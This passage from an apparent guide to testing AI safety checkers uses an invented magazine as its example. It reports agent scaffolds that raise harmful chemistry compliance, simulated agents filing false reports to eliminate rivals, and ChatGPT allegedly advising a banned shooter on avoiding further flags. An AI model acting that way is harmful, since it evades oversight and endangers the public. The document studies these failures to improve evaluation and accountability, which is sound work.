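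The limit means something different if the 300 cases are ordinary passages that the checker has passed. In the invented year, the checker passed 9,712 of the 10,000 passages. If lawyers read 300 of those 9,712 and find nothing wrong, as many as 1% of the 9,712, or 97 passages, could still be harmful. In that case, the checker would have caught 90 harmful passages and missed 97, a recall of 48%. To measure recall, the magazine needs cases it knows are harmful. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 300 from its own copy would take three years, so it will have to write most of them.

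### Testing the whole deployed system

Safety results for a model on its own may not hold once other software surrounds it. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested five agent systems for scientific research, each of which adds instructions, tools and repeated calls to a language model without retraining it. They used 50 requests for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful, and sent each one three times to the model alone and three times to each agent system. A request counted as a success if any of the three answers was harmful. These are the rates for direct requests, with no attempt to disguise their purpose:

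| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

GPT-5.2's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 20% and 24% in two of the systems and to 72% in a third, but hardly changed in the other two. The test used 50 requests, so a rise from 2% to 4% is one more request and could easily be chance. The rise to 20%, from one request to ten, is very unlikely to be chance. With GPT-6-Luna, compliance with direct requests did not rise, but a more persistent attack still worked better against all five systems than against the model alone.

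Lee and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the software caused the change in harmful answers. Better performance at science didn't predict it. ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 68% and DrugAgent lowered it to 28%, yet both made harmful answers more common. Refusal rates weren't a reliable measure of harm either. GPT-6-Luna refused 46% of direct requests by itself and only 9% inside DrugAgent, but gave harmful answers in under 3% of attempts either way. All these rates depend on the judgment of GPT-5.5, which scored every answer and was one of the models tested, and no chemist checked whether the answers would work.

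*Safety Under Scaffolding* found almost no such effect, but it tested properties such as bias and truthfulness, so the effect probably depends on the kind of harm. The magazine can't know in advance whether its own system will show the effect, so it should run even the "refusals only" version inside the full chain of search, planning, writing and headline agents. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, a prompt or a tool.

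The requests should also resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests before release are a poor guide to how often failures will occur in use, because the prompts are unrepresentative and models can often recognise them as tests. They instead take real conversations from an earlier model and have the new one write the next answer. Among categories of failure whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they report that this method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time for GPT-5.4.

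Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, which anyone can download. They ran OpenAI's models with all their usual safeguards and compared the results with real traffic. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and the errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. Forecasts this imprecise can be used to detect a problem ten times as common as expected, but not to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 8%. The magazine's requests and source files from last year are a better source than WildChat, and it can replay them through each version of the system.

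### Who scores the outputs

With thousands of outputs to score, the magazine will need a model as judge, and that model should not be the checker. A checker that scores its own test can't show any misses, because it has already classified every output it let through as safe. A company's definition of safety can be circular in the same way. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes that, in practice, safety is often defined by what the deployed classifier flags.

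A separate judge makes mistakes too, and its accuracy can hide them. Asad and colleagues compared two automatic evaluators with human labels on 315 responses from their debates:

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 87% | 89% |

Together, these figures imply that about 79% of the responses had the same human label. An evaluator that gave every response that label would have been right about 79% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o-mini. Of the responses with the rarer label, LlamaGuard classified only about 60% correctly and GPT-4o-mini about half. Asad and colleagues don't say which label was rarer, but it was probably "unsafe", since unsafe responses were a minority in their debates. If so, LlamaGuard missed about 40% of the unsafe responses.

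The experiment also used LlamaGuard both to select the responses the debaters should learn from and to count the unsafe responses that remained. Some of the improvement from memory may therefore come from models learning what LlamaGuard flags.

Even if a judge makes the same errors in every version, it blurs the comparison. Suppose it recognises 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly marks 6% of safe ones as harmful. True rates of 10% and 8% then appear as 11.4% and 10.3%. Because the gap has shrunk to 1.1 points, the test needs about 13,000 cases per version instead of 3,200. If people have labelled a sample, the testers can recover the true rate with

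true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the judge's recall and *f* is the share of safe outputs that it marks as harmful. The correction removes the bias but not the need for more cases.

Errors that differ between versions are worse, because they can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 outputs that models had produced, mostly under attack, and that an automatic judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than guessing, and sometimes they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. One attack, which generates many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, looked like the strongest in one comparison but was the weakest after correction for the judge's false alarms. A checker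 that rewrites a draft until a model approves it tends to select for the opposite error, keeping drafts that the model wrongly rates as safe.

The result is too pessimistic for ordinary use. The judges were old, and the sample left out everything StrongREJECT had passed, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Newer judges agree with people much more closely on obvious harm. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human who couldn't see its verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on which of 185 responses contained useful harmful content. A detector that looked for fixed phrases missed most of the unsafe responses. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between a model and human labellers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

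LLM judges agree less when the harm is less obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers to two groups of questions. The first group covered violence, crime and similar harms, and the second covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers in the second group unsafe, while the other judges rated far more of them safe.

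They also translated the answers into five languages to test whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. On the second group, the model Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. Its alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same label. Defamation probably resembles financial advice more than violence in this respect, so a judge with a kappa of 0.86 on dangerous chemistry may not do as well on the magazine's accusations.

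The remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs from every version of the system. The sample should include outputs the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that the labels can be used to measure what the judge misses. The labellers should see the source file but not the judge's verdict or which version produced the text. Two lawyers should label some of the same outputs, because the judge can't be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

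### Harm outside the test

Even a well-scored test counts harmful outputs rather than injuries. A person refused by one chatbot may ask another, use a search engine or give up, and the test can't show which. This matters less for defamation, because a false accusation harms its subject only if the magazine prints it, but the editor might have cut it without the checker's help. In an invented example, the checker correctly flags 90 passages in a year. The editor would have caught 70 of them, and one in ten of the other 20 would have led to a complaint, so the checker has prevented two complaints. A vendor who reports 90 "prevented harms" hasn't subtracted the passages the editor would have caught or those that wouldn't have led to a complaint.

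Very little field data is public. Companies sometimes report how often their systems act, but they seldom report how often the systems are right, and they almost never report what happened to people as a result. There appears to be no published count of injuries, lawsuits or complaints before and after a company started using a checker for AI text.

Anthropic publishes more than most, but its figures mainly concern accounts:

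| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | – | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The table combines Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) with the company's reports for late 2024 and late 2025. The share of successful appeals tripled between the last two periods, which could mean more wrongful bans, a fairer appeals process or a change in who appeals. Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to content, such as living in an unsupported region. Few people appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes, compared with the 42,000 that Anthropic overturned. The true figure is probably much lower, because people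 who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Two other papers report results from real traffic. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a model-based checker for agents' actions that ran beside a rule-based filter for 11 days, flagging calls but not blocking them. Over 30,204 calls, it flagged 157 that the rules had passed and wrongly flagged four. This suggests that it caught some harmful calls the rules missed, but the reviewer was the checker's developer, who knew its verdicts and reviewed only a sample of the 157. Nobody looked for harmful calls that both systems had passed. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk model that has run for months on two online services. It released accounts or content equal to about 20% of an older filter's false alarms, but the paper withholds absolute volumes, thresholds and confidence intervals, and treats the results as evidence that the system works,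 not as a measure of its effect.

The clearest before-and-after comparison is an outside study of images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that about half of the sampled images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. A checker may have caused the fall, but on 9 January X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers, who had previously made only 22% of the images.

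Meanwhile, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than X. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the great majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. These findings don't prove that users moved from X to the app, but they show that a real improvement in one place can be weak evidence about total harm.

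The magazine itself will receive too few legal complaints to show soon whether the checker reduces harm. If it received six in the year before it installed the checker and three in the year after, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the checker had no effect. To detect a halving of complaints with 80% power, the magazine would need about eight years of data from before installation and another eight from after.

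A quicker method is to run the checker for a few months without showing editors its flags. Before each issue goes to print, a lawyer reviews the passages that the checker flagged but the editor approved. This lets the magazine count the harmful passages that only the checker caught, without exposing readers to them.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who reports that a checker reduces harm should supply the following:

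| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the generator, checkers, prompts, tools and policy, and whether the test covered the whole chain, including the editor |
| Comparisons | Results with refusals only and with a simple checker, beside those for the full design |
| Cases | Numbers of harmful and harmless cases, who wrote them, how many are variants of one another, and whether the developers had seen them |
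| Attempts | Number of tries per request, and whether one harmful answer counts as a success |
| Outcomes | Counts of harmful text, usable safe text and no usable text for each version |
| Threshold | How the testers chose it, and the false-alarm rate at which they compared the versions |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for every difference, and an upper limit wherever the count is zero |
| Judge | Its model and prompt, and any connection with the generator or checker |
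| Human labels | How many, how the testers drew the sample, how well the labellers agreed, and the judge's recall and false-alarm rate in each category |
| Real use | The expected base rate, and the checker's precision at that rate |
| Cost | Money, delay and hours of human review per 1,000 outputs |
| Field data | Share of outputs blocked, appeals and their results, complaints before and after, and anything else that changed at the same time |
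| Interests | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could have stopped publication |

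## Deciding what happens after a flag

The magazine's tests count all false alarms equally, but the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the checker wrongly flags a sentence about the businessperson's conviction and sends it to an editor, the editor loses a few minutes. If a chatbot company calls the police because of a mistaken flag, officers may turn up at the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story.

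### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | Who learns of the flag | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Silent rewrite | Nobody | An accurate sentence becomes vague or wrong, and nobody knows to correct it |
| Visible refusal | The user | The user rewords the request or gives up |
| Human review | A reviewer | Staff time, a delay, and a stranger reading private text |
| Account suspension | The user | Loss of the account and the work in it until an appeal succeeds |
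| Report to the authorities | The police, and often the user's family | A police visit or investigation, which no appeal can undo |

False alarms are hardest to find when the agent rewrites text silently. If it changes "was convicted" to "faced allegations", an editor who never sees the original wording has no reason to complain. The magazine should therefore display every rewrite beside the original. A visible refusal annoys more people, but they can object, and their objections reveal which rules are too strict. However, it also shows an attacker which wordings fail.

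OpenAI has added several steps between a refusal and a permanent ban. ChatGPT can now end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and if this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Users who ask for sexual material involving children see a warning that directs them to specialist support and lose access for 24 hours, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports. When a suspension ends automatically, a user suspended by mistake regains access without having to win an appeal.

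OpenAI also notifies parents when a linked teenage account breaks its rules on violence (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). A parent may be better placed to help than the police, but a false alarm could cause serious trouble for a teenager in an unsafe home.

A deployer can work out how sure it needs to be before it responds. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *B* the benefit of responding to a correct flag, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response does more good than harm if

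*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that stopping an unsupported accusation saves the magazine £990 on average, and that reviewing an acceptable passage wastes £10 of an editor's time. Review is then worthwhile if more than 1% of flags are correct. Deleting the passage without review might cost £500 when the flag is wrong, because the profile loses an important fact. Automatic deletion would then be worthwhile only if more than about 34% of flags were correct. In the invented year only 31% were, so the magazine should review flagged passages rather than delete them automatically.

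### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

OpenAI decided that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account didn't meet its threshold for a police report, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). About a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence, and some recommended contacting Canadian police before the company's leaders decided against it (The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to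 call the police* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal).

OpenAI staff disagreed about more than this one account. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relies on the Journal, describes a meeting that summer where staff discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its legal team argued for more privacy.

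The ban closed the account that OpenAI was watching, but Van Rootselaar soon opened a second one. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns, tactics* (2026) reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban. She said she had named a famous real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed that the scenario wasn't real. ChatGPT then gave her advice on avoiding further flags. The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, bases its account on three unnamed sources and on chat material that its reporter reviewed. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary admits that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

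On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, injured about two dozen other people, and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it heard of the shooting.

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met the company. It describes looser criteria for police reports, under which a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

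O'Leary says the work with outside experts on the criteria dates to "several months ago", so some of it may have happened before the shooting. She doesn't say whether OpenAI applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Any deployer that lowers a threshold should recheck its old cases, because the people in them may still be dangerous.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April for not alerting the police. That month, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court. Another 30 people who were present at the shooting did the same on 2 September. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies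 that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia and the local school district have also sued.

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as of advice on making weapons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). On 17 December, Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

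OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged Van Rootselaar's account, had people review it, banned it and did not report her to the police, and that she had a second account. It denies the plaintiffs' allegations about who overruled the investigators and their allegation that ChatGPT pushed her towards the attack. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, but the police would have learned in June 2025, eight months before the school attack, that a troubled teenager had written about attacking a mall.

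### The Doe and Raine lawsuits

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people upheld an automated flag but didn't report it. The complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in California in April 2026, alleges that a person reversed one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the complaint at length. According to the complaint, an automated system flagged a 53-year-old man's account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. His chats allegedly named people he was stalking. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account.

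The plaintiff is the man's former girlfriend. She says she reported him to OpenAI in November, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. Her complaint also says that police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony charges, including assault with a deadly weapon, and that he was later found incompetent to stand trial. These are one side's allegations, and they don't include the reviewer's reasons. Even so, they suggest that a report from someone who knows the user should reopen a case that a reviewer has cleared, because that person may have facts that weren't in the chats.

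In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025 after 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents, Matt and Maria, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the death in whole or in part to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. The parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged many of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If this is true, the checker worked but nothing happened when it raised a flag, a problem that a test of recall would not have revealed.

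A police report would rarely be the best response to a user who is thinking about suicide. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help, but it sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who can contact the police (Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*).

### Whether companies should have to report

One argument for a duty to report is that the company may be the only one that knows about the danger. Banning a dangerous user does not protect the people that user has threatened. British Columbia also argues that privacy was a weak excuse, because OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location. OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman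 for 'aiding and abetting'*.

Without a legal duty to report threats, a company sets its own standard for reporting and can change it at any time. The Next Web noted in April that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they find. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them.

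US law sets a precedent by requiring online services to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*). But possessing such an image is itself a crime, and software can often match it against known images, whereas reporting a violent conversation requires someone to predict what the user will do.

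Most of those predictions will be wrong, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Mint describes a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders chose not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. Most parents at that school would probably have wanted a report anyway. The Tumbler Ridge case became known because an attack followed. Accounts with similar conversations but no attack seldom become public, so famous cases make flags look like better predictors than they are.

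OpenAI says it is cautious because of privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. A mistaken visit could also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If people expect a chatbot to report them, those with frightening thoughts may stop telling it about them. Many of these people would never act on their thoughts and might have accepted help. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because a company can't count the conversations people avoid.

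The formula for responding to a flag helps explain why reasonable people may agree about how dangerous a user is and still disagree about calling the police, because they differ on how likely the police are to prevent an attack. Suppose a wrongful police visit does one hundredth as much harm as an attack. If a report always prevented the attack, it would be justified when the probability of an attack was about 1%. If the police could prevent only one attack in ten, the required probability would rise to 9%.

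OpenAI has since begun to report much more often. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but gave no baseline for comparison. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, at least 26 times the annual figure in the Journal's report. Some of the increase may come from more users or better detection, and the total doesn't show how many referrals were justified. A legal duty to report would be easier to defend if it also required companies to publish how many accounts they flagged, how many they reported, and what the police found. Otherwise, a company penalized only for missed reports has a strong incentive to report too many. OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027.

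### Adding human review

People can use information that a checker doesn't have. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. At the magazine, an editor can phone the reporter and ask whether a missing court document exists.

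Review takes a lot of labour at scale. The earlier example of a weapons checker produced 595 flags per million exchanges, of which 95 were correct. For a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the workload would be:

| Task | Number per day | Time for each | Total hours | People needed, at 6 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read each flagged exchange | 5,950 | 5 minutes | 496 | 83 |
| Investigate 2% of flags in depth | 119 | 4 hours | 476 | 79 |

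The 2% of cases that need a closer look take almost as much time as reading all of the flags. Even four hours may not be enough to review a heavy user's logs. The court dispute over Van Rootselaar's logs concerned more than 4,000 pages, according to Infobae. At a minute per page, reading them would take one person about 67 hours. Reviewers therefore usually have to judge an extract, and their verdict can depend on which extract they see.

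Making the checker more precise saves more labour than making readers faster. The Indian Express reports that in early tests, a new OpenAI classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. In the example, the same improvement would reduce the number of readers from 83 to 43 and raise precision from 16% to 31%.

Human review also fails if people stop making their own judgements. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a computer's verdict without checking it properly. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may develop the opposite habit and dismiss flags unread. Consider the magazine's 288 flags, 90 of which are correct, and an editor who is right 90% of the time after reading a passage carefully:

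| How the editor works | Harmful passages approved | Acceptable passages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every flagged passage | 9 | 20 |
| Accepts half of the flags unread | 5 | 109 |
| Dismisses half of the flags unread | 50 | 10 |

An editor who accepts half of the flags unread lets slightly less harm through but stops more than five times as many acceptable passages. An editor who dismisses half of them unread does much worse on safety, because more than half of the harmful passages that the checker caught go into print. In all three cases, the magazine's log would show that a person had reviewed every flag.

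The magazine can measure both habits by planting passages with known answers among the real ones. If one group of editors approves 36 of 40 acceptable passages shown without a flag, and a similar group approves only 20 of the same passages shown with one, the flag probably caused the gap. Editors could also record their own verdict before seeing the checker's reasons, though this takes longer.

The magazine should also make clear who may overrule a reviewer. The parties in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits still disagree about who made the final decision. The magazine should record who overrules a lawyer's objection and why, and should not let the person responsible for the issue's sales make that decision alone.

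### When agents report each other

In a system with many agents, the agents themselves may raise the flags. The magazine might buy drafts from several outside agents that compete for space, and let each one report rivals that break the policy. An agent could then use a report to eliminate a competitor.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. Some were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others were prompted to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and removed agents earned nothing for the remaining rounds.

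At first, any report removed the agent it targeted. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to get rid of competitors. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, since an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone else.

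The researchers then had a small language model check each report before acting on it. This stopped some false reports, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing agents that filed false reports discouraged this, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

A better solution was to track how reliable each agent's reports had been. If the small model has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, then

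reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the software checks the target only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. An agent with three rejected reports and none confirmed has a reliability of 1/3, so it needs two reports to trigger one.

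An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. In the strictest version, each false report therefore counts more than the one before:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

With *k* = 3, three rejected reports reduce a new agent's reliability to 2/21, or about 0.1. The agent would then have to report the same target seven times to trigger a check.

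Ye and Steinhardt scored each method by how well it removed agents that broke the rules while sparing those that didn't. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random:

| Method | Marketing, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishing, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, agents told explicitly to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
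| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Track reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Track reliability, with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

The best method tested had half the wrongful removal rate of removing every reported agent, with the same rate of correct removals. Tracking reliability with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing false reporters worked far better when agents lied constantly, but it did worse than chance with the fine-tuned chatbots. A deployer that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect has good reason to choose reliability tracking because it is more consistent.

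These simulations are simplified, and half of the agents in them misbehave, a much higher share than most deployers would expect. A language model decided which agents had really broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge in 81% to 89% of cases. None of the misbehaving agents tried to trick the model that checked the reports, though a determined attacker probably would.

The magazine could use the same approach for complaints from outside. After the profile appears online, the businessperson's public relations firm might set up an agent that sends hundreds of complaints about it. The magazine should check the complaints against the source file rather than take the article down because there are so many, and give the firm's later complaints lower priority if the early ones prove false. Complaints about someone's safety should be an exception. If the firm reports that the article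 reveals a home address, an editor should look at once, however many of the firm's earlier complaints were false.

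## Assigning responsibility for misses and wrongful blocks

If a complaint about the profile is right, someone has to answer for the error. That could be the developer of the generator, the maker of the checker, the magazine that deployed both, the author of the policy, the editor who approved the page, or the reporter who compiled the source file. Two hypothetical errors show how much responsibility depends on what went wrong.

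### One miss and one wrongful block

The miss starts with a reporter's note that a court convicted the businessperson of fraud in 2019, a claim the generator repeats in the profile. The source file also contains a court record showing that prosecutors dropped the charge. Under entry D1, only judgments, official findings and signed statements count as support, but the legal agent treats the note as support and passes the sentence. The editor sees no flag and approves the page, and the businessperson sues.

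The legal agent wrongly blocks a true sentence, "He admitted moving the pension money." A pensioner recorded the admission at a public meeting and gave the recording to the reporter, but D1 doesn't list recordings as support, so the agent is following the rule. The editor, an hour from deadline, deletes the sentence. Nobody sues, and the pensioner learns of the cut from the printed magazine.

| Party | The miss | The wrongful block |
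|---|---|---|
| Developer of the generator | Knew that its model often repeats errors in its instructions; could train it to point out conflicting documents | Had no part in it |
| Maker of the checker | Knew the model's general miss rate but nothing about this file; could retrain the model | Had little part in it, because the model followed the rule |
| The magazine | Knew from its tests that the checker misses about one harmful passage in ten; could have a lawyer read every accusation of crime | Knew that most flags are false alarms; could give editors time to question them |
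| Author of the policy | Had written a clear rule; could add an example about reporters' notes | Should have known that reporters use recordings; could add them to the list |
| Reporter | Had the court record; could correct the note | Knew that the recording was genuine; could ask the pensioner for a signed statement |
| Editor | Saw a draft without flags; could open the source file | Saw the flag; could listen to the recording |

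The reporter and the checker share most of the blame for the miss, while the policy's author is mainly to blame for the block. The magazine's log would list the miss as a routine pass and the block of the true sentence as a success, so an investigator has to compare both verdicts with the source file.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. Thompson asks whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether that person has a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person did, and he also rejects blaming the organisation as a whole, because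 that tends to excuse everyone in it.

By this standard, the reporter can't plead ignorance of a court record in their own file. The editor has a better excuse for the miss, but a weaker one for the block, because the flag identified the sentence and the recording was available. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so blaming the reporter doesn't clear the magazine. The magazine knew how often its checker missed harmful passages but didn't have a lawyer read every accusation of crime.

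Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are usually responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from examples may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what they do. The legal agent's mistake looks like such a case, because nobody told it to accept a reporter's note and nobody could have found that habit by reading its code.

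Critics doubt that the gap is so wide. Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) argues that automated systems usually act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can change them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard points out that blame is only one way of holding someone responsible, and that people can also reasonably demand an explanation or a remedy. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think the problem is real but divide it into four. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who must explain a decision to the people it affected, who must answer to the public, or who must prevent the next error.

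For a tested checker, the critics have the better case. The magazine can't predict which passages the checker will miss, but in the invented year it expects the checker to miss about ten of 100, and a company that accepts a known error rate is responsible for accepting it. Matthias's argument is stronger when the checker works on unfamiliar text and its error rate is unknown. But then the magazine can be blamed for relying on the checker without measuring that rate.

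### The nearest human

In practice, the blame often falls on whoever last handled the system. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many people blamed the operators. A control room light had shown only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

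A checker's "pass" can mislead an editor in a similar way. It means only that the model found no violation, and the passage may still contain one. The checker passes 9,712 passages in the invented year. Spending two minutes comparing each with its source file would take about 324 hours, or 54 six-hour working days. If the magazine doesn't provide that time, it shouldn't treat the editor's approval as proof that the editor checked the facts.

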